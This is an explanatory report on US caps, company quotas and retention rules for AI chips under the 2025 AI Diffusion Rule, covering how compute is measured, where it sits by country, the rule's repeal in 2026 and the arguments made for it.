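# Caps, quotas and retention rules on AI computing power by country

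## AI computing power and why the United States can restrict it

Caps, quotas and retention rules on AI computing power are government limits on how many advanced AI chips companies may install and where. The United States has gone furthest with them because American companies design most of these chips, and American law applies to many of them even when they are made abroad. The US government has restricted sales to China and several other countries since 2022. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers with different access to chips. It never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. Similar proposals are still under discussion, and much of the disagreement about them is about what the hardware does, who makes it and where it is now.

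### What AI chips do

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. To train the model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights but still takes a full round of calculations for each word or piece of a word in the answer. Engineers call the computing power for training and inference "compute".

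Most of that arithmetic is multiplying grids of numbers, and the multiplications can run at the same time. This suits the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip first designed for drawing images. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia, the dominant designer, adapted its GPUs to AI. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones and allow faster arithmetic. In 2017 it added "tensor cores". Each of the first tensor cores could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs has doubled about every 1.43 years, so a legal limit set at a fixed amount of computing power becomes tighter every year relative to what everyone else is installing.

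The largest projects put many of these chips in one place. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts of power, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

### Why governments regulate chips and not data or talent

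AI development needs compute, data and talent, and a government could try to restrict any of them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that compute is easier to restrict than the other two. Data can be copied at almost no cost, and researchers can change employers or countries, but chips are physical objects with serial numbers and customs records, and a large installation uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. They add that compute is the quickest input to build up, because a data center is useful from the day it comes online, while engineers take years to train. They also argue that every buyer of advanced chips depends on a handful of suppliers, so a government has few companies to regulate.

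All this makes chips easier to track than data, though still not easy. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute (a unit explained below) into China through 2025, a more than fivefold range. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 60-odd giant data centers operating or under construction in July 2026 amounted to only roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. The rest is in smaller or less conspicuous places.

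### How the law measures a chip

To limit compute, a regulator needs a unit. US export law uses total processing performance, or TPP: the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the sum is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP.

Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from raising or lowering the score by changing the number format. The H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same.

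License applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, according to the regulations as reproduced on the site CustomsMobile. A thousand H100s therefore count as about 15.8 million TPP. To make such figures easier to read, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 270 billion TPP, and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year.

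Total processing performance (TPP) counts a chip's arithmetic but not its memory, and a chip running a model often spends much of its time waiting for memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, addressed this in January 2026, when it agreed to consider certain chip sales to China case by case. It limited these sales to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits. It has the same TPP as the H100 but runs many models better because its memory is larger and faster, so a cap on TPP alone would treat the two chips as equal. The gap between raw compute and the capacity to run models is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

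### Why US law applies to chips made in Taiwan

Advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that account for over 60 percent of all AI compute, by Stanford HAI's count. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. To do so, it needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three inputs that every top chip needs: silicon wafers from TSMC's most advanced lines, a packaging process that TSMC also runs, and high-bandwidth memory. A shortage of any one of them delays chip production.

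Only the first of these companies is American, and a chip can go from a Taiwanese plant to a server hall in Southeast Asia without entering the United States. The US government can still regulate that chip through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export regulations to foreign-made chips that meet two conditions. The chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product, and it must be bound for a destination or buyer that the rule covers. Leading chip plants all use American tools and design software, so their chips nearly always meet the first condition, and whether the rule applies usually depends on the destination or buyer.

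BIS has written several versions of the rule for different targets and added more in December 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, 2024). *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a case that shows the effect. BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its list of restricted parties. Any foundry (a plant that makes chips to other companies' designs) then needed a BIS license to send these entities the chips they had designed.

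Foreign companies obey largely because they would otherwise lose American equipment, software and customers. The restrictions also depend on the cooperation of the Dutch, Taiwanese and other allied governments. Chips are currently scarce, which adds to American leverage. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argued in May that chip production had become the binding constraint on new AI data centers, because new factories take years to build. A buyer refused by the United States will have trouble finding a substitute, at least while Chinese production remains a small fraction of Nvidia's.

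### Where the compute is

About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, 14 percent were in China, and less than 5 percent were in the European Union, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Using customs records and Chinese production data, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, which also gives China about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is lower because its average chip is weaker, which is why shares should be counted in TPP rather than units.

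| What the figure counts | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known large clusters, by location | 2025 | about 75% | 14% | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| AI compute acquired, by location | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute newly acquired, by location | First half of 2026 | 78% | no figure | 何 |

These numbers are uncertain, partly because public information about clusters is limited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its widely used dataset of clusters covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity in March 2025, though it judges the split between countries to be broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Customs data don't depend on sites being announced, but smugglers falsify their paperwork,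 and Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of all the compute in China by the end of 2025. The basic ranking of countries holds despite these gaps, but the data are not precise enough to support conclusions based on a difference of four or five percentage points in China's share.

### Location, owner and user

The table assigns each chip to the country where it is located, but the chip's owner may be headquartered in a second country and its user may be in a third. For example, a Singaporean company can own a data center in Malaysia and rent its machines over a network to a customer in Shanghai, who uses them to train models. This is called remote access.

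Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. Compute is hardest to count by user because most developers of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached, rent the chips they train on from the companies that own them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

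Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a data center's location gives the host state considerable power over its compute, since the state can tax the data center, inspect it and require that certain data stay in the country. They concede that a Microsoft data center in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated and that the host does not automatically control the models inside. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found that the number of AI supply chain positions a country's companies hold can differ widely from the number located on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions while Switzerland hosts one, and Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnam hosts four. They conclude that neither a headquarters nor a site is enough by itself to establish government control. American regulators already use both headquarters and location. Guidance that BIS issued on May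 31, 2026, confirms that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license for advanced chips even when it operates outside China (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

A country cap limits the total compute that exporters may send to one country in a set period, regardless of who owns it. A company quota limits the compute that one approved company may install in a given country or group of countries. A retention rule requires a company to keep a stated share of its compute at home or in allied countries, so it can expand elsewhere only as fast as it expands there. All three apply to chips and the companies that own them, so a customer who rents compute by the hour can avoid them unless the regulator adds a separate rule for users.

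### Five risks that pull against each other

People who defend or attack these measures often speak of "security" as if it were one thing. At least five dangers are in play.

The most familiar worry is that a rival, in practice China, will overtake the United States in AI and gain military and economic power from it. A related worry is diversion or theft: chips may pass from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one, or someone may steal a model's weights and run the model without having trained it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A third worry is misuse by a larger number of actors, including criminals and terrorists as well as states. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary of the 2025 rule by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists keeping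 advanced AI from malicious actors first among the rule's purposes.

Another danger is an unsafe race or a war. Developers who feel a competitor close behind may skip safety work, and a state that fears falling behind may attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. This has already happened in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, when an Iranian drone strike hit an Amazon data center. The last danger is that a government or a few companies gain too much power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc that hosts much of the world's compute to the oil exporters of OPEC, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of supply could be enough to do real harm if its holder could credibly take it offline. They present this as a reason for democracies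 to build data centers, but a country that hosts almost none could also see it as a reason to worry about the United States.

A measure that lowers one of these risks can easily raise another. A strict retention rule keeps chips and weights where American agencies can guard them, but it also concentrates more of the world's compute in a country that already has about 70 percent of it. Generous sales abroad spread compute more widely, but they also add warehouses from which chips can disappear. A longer American lead might give developers time to be careful, or it might convince the country behind to act before the gap grows.

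## How the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule capped countries and companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put all three kinds of limit into one regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Its earlier controls had targeted China and other countries of concern, where it thought even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military. The new rule covered large quantities of chips going everywhere else. BIS explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that training a frontier model takes a large cluster of chips, so the government could influence where companies train such models by controlling where they build those clusters.

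Under the rule, anyone exporting an advanced AI chip to any country, even Canada, would need a license from BIS unless an exemption applied. The requirement covered any chip of 4,800 TPP or more, a little under a third of an H100, and some weaker chips with high performance for their area. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign-made chips bound for any country. The tiers, caps and quotas determined who could export without a license, who would probably get one and who would not.

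### Who was in each tier

The official text contains a list of favored countries, a list of restricted ones and a remainder. Commentators call these the three tiers.

The top tier was the United States and 18 allies. Ten of the allies belong to the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The European Union's other 17 members were not in the top tier. The remaining eight allies were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose places whose governments work to prevent diversion and whose companies would use advanced AI in ways that serve shared security interests.

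The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Group D:5 in US export law). *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS kept its strict policy toward these countries and would normally refuse a license.

Every other country was in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120. They included India, Brazil, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Switzerland and Poland.

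A company could buy chips without a license only if its data center was in a top-tier country and its ultimate parent company was headquartered in one. An Emirati company building in France would need a license, and a Chinese company would probably be refused one wherever it built. Top-tier buyers also had to sign a certificate promising not to resell the chips outside the tier or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the kind of model whose weights BIS was controlling. The seller had to file this certificate with BIS only for buyers receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

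### The country cap

Each middle-tier country had the same cap, 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 through 2027. In H100s that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900.

The cap did not depend on a country's population or wealth, so India and Iceland had the same one. A government could raise its cap by up to 100 percent, to about 99,800 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. BIS published a list for countries that had done this, but it was empty when the rule came out.

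BIS would count the chips it had licensed for a country since the start of 2025 toward that country's cap. Chips that arrived earlier wouldn't count, and chips that failed, went missing or moved elsewhere would free up room. BIS would presume in favor of approving licenses until a country reached its cap, then refuse any more. Each applicant would have to attach a purchase order and, in most cases, ship within one year instead of the usual four, which would make it hard for an exporter to reserve part of a country's cap for chips that nobody had ordered. BIS planned to publish the running totals online.

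Since the cap was in TPP, the number of chips it covered depended on the model.

| Chip | TPP per chip (approx.) | Chips under the cap | Chips under a doubled cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 49,900 | 99,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 44,000 |
| GB300 (each GPU) | 60,000 | 13,200 | 26,300 |

The cap allowed a country the same total TPP whether it bought H100s or GB300s, though it would need fewer GB300s. The country would still fall behind everyone else. The Stargate site in Abilene has about 100,000 GB200 chips, which belong to the same generation as the B200. All the licensed buyers in a middle-tier country at its basic cap could together have had fewer than a quarter as many B200s for three years. The cap equals about 0.3 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. If world compute kept growing at 3.3 times a year, the same cap would be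 less than 0.1 percent of the total a year later.

BIS set no figures beyond 2027. It said it would review the caps every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, so it could have raised them. The rule did not adjust them automatically.

### Small orders and factories

A buyer in a middle-tier country, such as a university or a hospital chain, could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. These chips didn't count toward the country's cap, because BIS counted only licensed ones.

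BIS attached conditions to prevent abuse of the exemption. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries couldn't each claim 1,700 chips. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. But BIS didn't limit how many unrelated buyers in one country could use the exemption. If thirty of them bought the maximum, they would bring in more compute each year than the country cap allowed over three years.

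BIS described the exempt quantity as well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models, and a rough calculation supports this. The rule treated a model as sensitive if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. If chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed during training, 1,700 H100s would need about 4.7 years to perform that many operations, and the model would be out of date by then.

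By the same calculation, however, all 49,900 H100s allowed under the country cap would reach the rule's threshold for a sensitive model in about 59 days if they were used to train one model. The cap would therefore not have kept a middle-tier country below that threshold if its buyers pooled their chips. BIS intended these countries to be able to build models "short of the frontier", and it expected the frontier to keep moving.

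A separate exemption let private companies receive chips without a license, and outside the cap, to develop, manufacture or store products. Much AI server assembly takes place in middle-tier countries, and counting every chip that passed through an assembly plant would have used up the cap quickly. Companies using the exemption had to track the chips entering and leaving each facility, and they couldn't train models on them.

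### Quotas for approved companies

A company that wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year could compete for a share of the country cap or apply to become a validated end user, meaning a buyer that BIS approved in advance. The national version of this status, one of two that BIS offered, let a company build in one named country, up to a quota that rose over time.

| Period | Quota per company, per country (TPP) | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
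|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The quota grew by 20,000 H100s a quarter at first and by 50,000 a quarter from the spring of 2026. Every figure in the official schedule equals a round number of chips at 15,825 TPP each, so officials evidently calculated the quotas in H100s. They said they had estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, and had set the quotas about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind that size.

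These quotas were separate from the country caps. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains this with an imaginary company, ABC. Until BIS approves ABC as a national validated end user, each chip ABC receives under a license counts against its host country's cap. After approval, ABC has its own quota, and its new chips no longer count against the country's cap.

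The "country cap" therefore didn't limit a country's total compute, which depended mostly on how many companies BIS was willing to approve. Three approved national companies could have installed a total of 300,000 H100-equivalents in one middle-tier country by the end of 2025, on top of the 49,900 for everyone else and whatever American cloud companies built there. In 2027 a single approved company's quota would have been more than six times the country cap. BIS openly wanted the caps to push companies to apply for approval, because approved companies had security duties that ordinary buyers didn't.

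Those duties were heavy. An approved company had to:

- avoid ties to the militaries and intelligence services of bottom-tier countries, and end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from those countries;
- meet the security standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor certify this every year;
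- build its server halls without windows, and protect the site with round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
- report its chips to BIS twice a year, facility by facility.

National applicants also had to list their customers and explain how they would prove the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested timing signals to nearby secure servers, since a chip moved far away takes longer to respond. BIS could also ask for an agreement with the host government first. One paragraph of the rule made such an agreement a condition for companies outside the top tier.

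### The retention rule

The other version of the status, the universal validated end user, was for companies headquartered in the top tier. With one approval, such a company could build data centers in any country outside the bottom tier, as long as it gave BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. This suited American cloud companies, which operate in dozens of countries and would otherwise have needed a separate approval for each.

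In return, the company had to limit where it placed its compute. It could place no more than 25 percent of its total outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States. Japanese or French companies didn't have to keep a minimum share in their own countries and could place any amount anywhere in the top tier.

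For an American company with one million H100-equivalents, the limits work out as follows.

| Where the compute is | Limit | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 |
| All countries outside the top tier | no more than 25% | up to 250,000 |
| Any one middle-tier country | no more than 7% | up to 70,000 |

A company that placed as much computing power abroad as the rule allowed would have 500,000 H100-equivalents at home, 250,000 in allied countries and 250,000 in the middle tier. It would need at least four middle-tier countries to hold that last 250,000, because three at 70,000 each would hold only 210,000. It could instead keep 750,000 at home and put none in allied countries.

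The effect on growth is easier to miss. Let *T* be the company's total compute and *C* its compute in one middle-tier country, say Malaysia. The rule requires that

*C* ≤ 0.07 × *T*.

If the company is already at the limit, it must install 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14.3, chips worldwide for each one it installs in Malaysia, counting that one. To go from 70,000 to 80,000 chips there, it would need a total of about 1,143,000, which is 143,000 more than it has. If exactly half of its compute was in the United States before, at least 71,000 of the new chips would have to go there. The other two limits work the same way but are looser. A company at the 25 percent limit must add four chips worldwide for each one it adds outside the top tier, and a company at the 50 percent limit must add one at home for each one abroad.

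Unlike the country cap, these limits don't become outdated as chips improve, because they are shares of a total that rises too. They tie a company's foreign expansion to how fast it can build at home, which depends on American power plants and planning permits as well as chips.

The percentage caps also gave large companies more room than small ones. At 7 percent, a company with one million H100-equivalents could install 70,000 in a given country, while a company with 200,000 could install only 14,000. The smaller company might have done better with the national version, which was also open to top-tier companies and had no percentage caps. The national quota was 100,000 at the end of 2025, which is less than 7 percent of a company's compute only if the company has more than about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By 2027 that threshold would have risen to almost 4.6 million. However, the company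 would have needed a new application for every country and might have faced additional conditions in each.

BIS would count all the advanced chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, including chips they designed themselves, and would check the American share each February 1 and August 1. Rented chips would count toward their owner's total. Because most developers of frontier models rent their chips, the retention rule applied mainly to cloud companies. Since the count was in TPP, a company could increase the computing power it was allowed to hold abroad by replacing old chips at home with new ones.

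### The control on model weights

Limits on chips do little if someone can copy a trained model and run it elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore created the first American export control on model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS chose training compute as a stand-in for ability because, for a given design, models trained with more compute generally perform better. It acknowledged that better measures might appear.

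Companies with headquarters in the top tier could hold controlled weights in any country outside the bottom tier if the facility met security requirements. BIS would refuse licenses to everyone else by default. BIS said it was this strict because a thief who succeeds once has the model permanently, and anyone with a copy can make more. The security rules covered slow leaks as well as break-ins. Companies had to limit how fast data could leave any system connected to the weights, and to add a tightly restricted interface wherever someone could extract the whole model in six months or less.

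BIS also wrote a new foreign direct product rule that put model weights produced on American-controlled chips under US export law, wherever the data center was. A middle-tier country that used its 49,900 H100s to train a model above the threshold could have needed a US license to send the weights to another country.

Published weights were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits to researchers and small businesses outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the original amount, whichever was higher.

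The threshold for closed models would also rise as open models improved, without any action by BIS. BIS exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open model, on the grounds that nobody has a reason to steal a model worse than one that is already free. The control would lose much of its effect if open models caught up with closed ones.

The rule did not restrict the use of a model over a network. A bank in Brazil, for example, could pay to query the most advanced American model but could not store the model's weights on its own machines.

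### Suspension, dispute and repeal

The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but companies didn't have to comply until May 15, and some security requirements were delayed until January 2026. Companies could use several of the exemptions before May 15, and *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, gave them a filing code for the small-order exemption.

Companies never had to comply with the caps and quotas. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Chip companies and allied governments had also protested the rule.

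The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months because the announcement alone didn't remove it. A replacement seemed close in February 2026, when BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew its draft on March 13 and announced nothing in its place, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report.

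Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required the Commerce Department to send it to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it took effect, and Congress could then vote it down. The department replied that it had done no more than start the repeal process and tell the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

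GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 12, 2026) accepted half of the department's argument. It agreed that there was nothing to review in the planned repeal, which was not yet a final act. But it found that the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, because it applied to every company, had future effect and was not part of any public comment process. The department should therefore have sent the order to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and that no valid act had excused companies from complying with it.

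The decision did not revive the caps, and BIS kept its policy of non-enforcement. But exporters were also unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country had needed a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), and BIS was not enforcing the new section. After exporters had waited more than a year for an answer, BIS confirmed in its guidance of May 31, 2026 that the requirement still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the suspension did not cover exports to arms-embargoed countries, or exports anywhere to companies headquartered in them.

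The formal repeal took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The official announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers the remote-access measures but not the repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the repeal in detail. BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several license exemptions and the control on model weights. It went back to requiring licenses for particular groups of countries and added five countries to those groups.

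Two parts of the rule survived, the exemption for factories and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Server manufacturers still need the exemption wherever a license requirement applies. Because of the worldwide scope, a chip made in Taiwan with American tools still falls under US export law when it goes to a buyer in Portugal or Kenya, even if the buyer needs no license. A future administration that wanted country caps again would have to write new license requirements, but it would already have legal authority over the chips.

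## The case for keeping most compute among close allies

The AI Diffusion Rule had supporters outside the Biden administration who wanted most of the world's AI compute to stay in the United States and a small group of allied countries. Most of their argument doesn't depend on the rule's particular numbers. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stated the administration's version of this position in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). He said the infrastructure for training frontier models would remain in the United States and closely allied countries while American AI spread around the world.

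Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), written for the policy research organization RAND, explained the rule's logic and described compute as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorsed the rule's core security aims but proposed narrower caps. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked for a simpler successor with the same purpose. The AI developer Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and make it stricter. Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, found much of the concept sound but worried about how it would work in practice.

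These supporters distinguished between hosting AI and using it. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" while frontier training stayed at home. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the rule, RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich said he thought Thailand would gain more from spending $5 billion to get its banks, utilities and hospitals using AI than from building its own AI data centers.

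### Compute as the scarce input

The argument starts from the claim that whoever has the most compute can build and run the best AI. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) based this claim on scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve as developers increase model size, training data and training compute. IAPS added that companies need compute to deploy a model widely as well as to develop it. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said in a talk that if the United States and its allies have such a large advantage in compute, "we should be careful where we send this" (reported in Combs, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*, 2025).

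Evidence suggests that China had less compute to work with. IAPS cited Epoch AI's finding that, as of January 2025, only three of the 29 known models trained at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 were Chinese. Anthropic cited Epoch AI's estimate that American developers had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates, the gap would widen by a factor of about 4.6 in three years. Both figures measure training compute, so they don't measure how much worse the Chinese models were as a result.

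Anthropic also expected extremely powerful AI by about 2027 and thought the first nation to develop it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. This forecast explains much of the urgency in its submission, which opposed even pausing the rule while officials revised it. Readers who expect AI to advance more slowly, or the advantage to be temporary, have less reason to accept the burdens of a worldwide licensing system.

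### What a host can inspect, secure and cut off

A company has little control over a chip after selling it. If the company keeps the chip in its own data center and rents out the computing power, it can check who the customer is and stop the service. Heim told ChinaTalk that this made computing power easier to govern than chips. He compared it to the banking system, where people have access on demand but someone else can cut them off. Political scientists call a state's use of such a position "weaponized interdependence".

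Winter-Levy describes how officials planned to have American cloud companies act as gatekeepers in countries where they worried about Chinese access. Approved local companies with a good security record could do the same. Gatekeepers have to keep checking, because chips can be moved after an inspection. Goodrich described reports of data centers where Nvidia confirmed that its chips were installed, and the operators packed them up and shipped them out once the inspectors had left.

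Supporters also wanted frontier models to run in places they considered secure, because stolen weights could give adversaries what IAPS calls a "compute shortcut". The Bureau of Industry and Security was also concerned that a capable model could help people without expert training produce chemical or biological weapons at low cost.

Cloud companies can already identify and disconnect customers, so this part of the argument depends little on forecasts. But much of that control comes from operating the data center, and Microsoft can disconnect a customer in Abu Dhabi as easily as one in Virginia. Keeping the data center in the United States matters more if the danger is the host government, which could seize the machines or demand access to them.

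### Fewer chips to divert

Chips that never leave the United States or a close ally are harder to smuggle into China. Supporters worried mainly about intermediaries in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese buyers were setting up shell companies there faster than American agencies could identify them, and that a worldwide license requirement would leave fewer places to hide. Goodrich thought BIS needed such a system because it had few enforcement staff and no record of where the chips were.

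Malaysia was the most common example on ChinaTalk. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said it was adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other Chinese companies. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, asked what share of the chips going to such countries ended up serving China. Goodrich answered that nobody outside the supply chain really knew.

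The smuggling cases vary in how much they prove. Anthropic cited a $390 million case in Singapore involving servers with Nvidia chips allegedly meant for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Singapore was in the rule's middle tier. Anthropic also cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company. Those chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. A data center GPU costs around $30,000, so they can't have been the chips frontier developers want. South Korea was also in the top tier, where the rule set no cap.

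Diversion clearly happens, but supporters of a cap had to infer how much it would reduce diversion. A smuggler needs only a small share of a country's imports and could have used the exemption for small orders. Anthropic saw this problem and asked BIS to lower the exemption's limit of 1,700 H100s, an order worth about $40 million.

A cap on imports also does little about chips already installed abroad. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the rule as a "full-stack approach" that closes gaps in hardware controls and cloud access and also covers stolen model weights. Heim was more cautious, saying the rule didn't solve the problem of Chinese companies renting chips in countries like Malaysia. CNAS recommended keeping the controls on model weights for this reason. If the government dropped them, CNAS wanted cloud companies to verify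 the identity of anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model.

### Access in exchange for security

The leverage argument is that countries and companies will accept American conditions because they want American chips and can't get equivalents elsewhere. Officials had seen this work with G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to China. Under controls introduced in 2023, G42 needed a US license to buy advanced chips. Winter-Levy recounts that after months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and in return received access to Nvidia chips.

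The negotiations took too long to repeat country by country, so the AI Diffusion Rule replaced them with a standard offer of more chips for any company or government that accepted its security conditions. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that BIS gained considerable leverage over data center operators by first restricting exports everywhere and then exempting those who complied.

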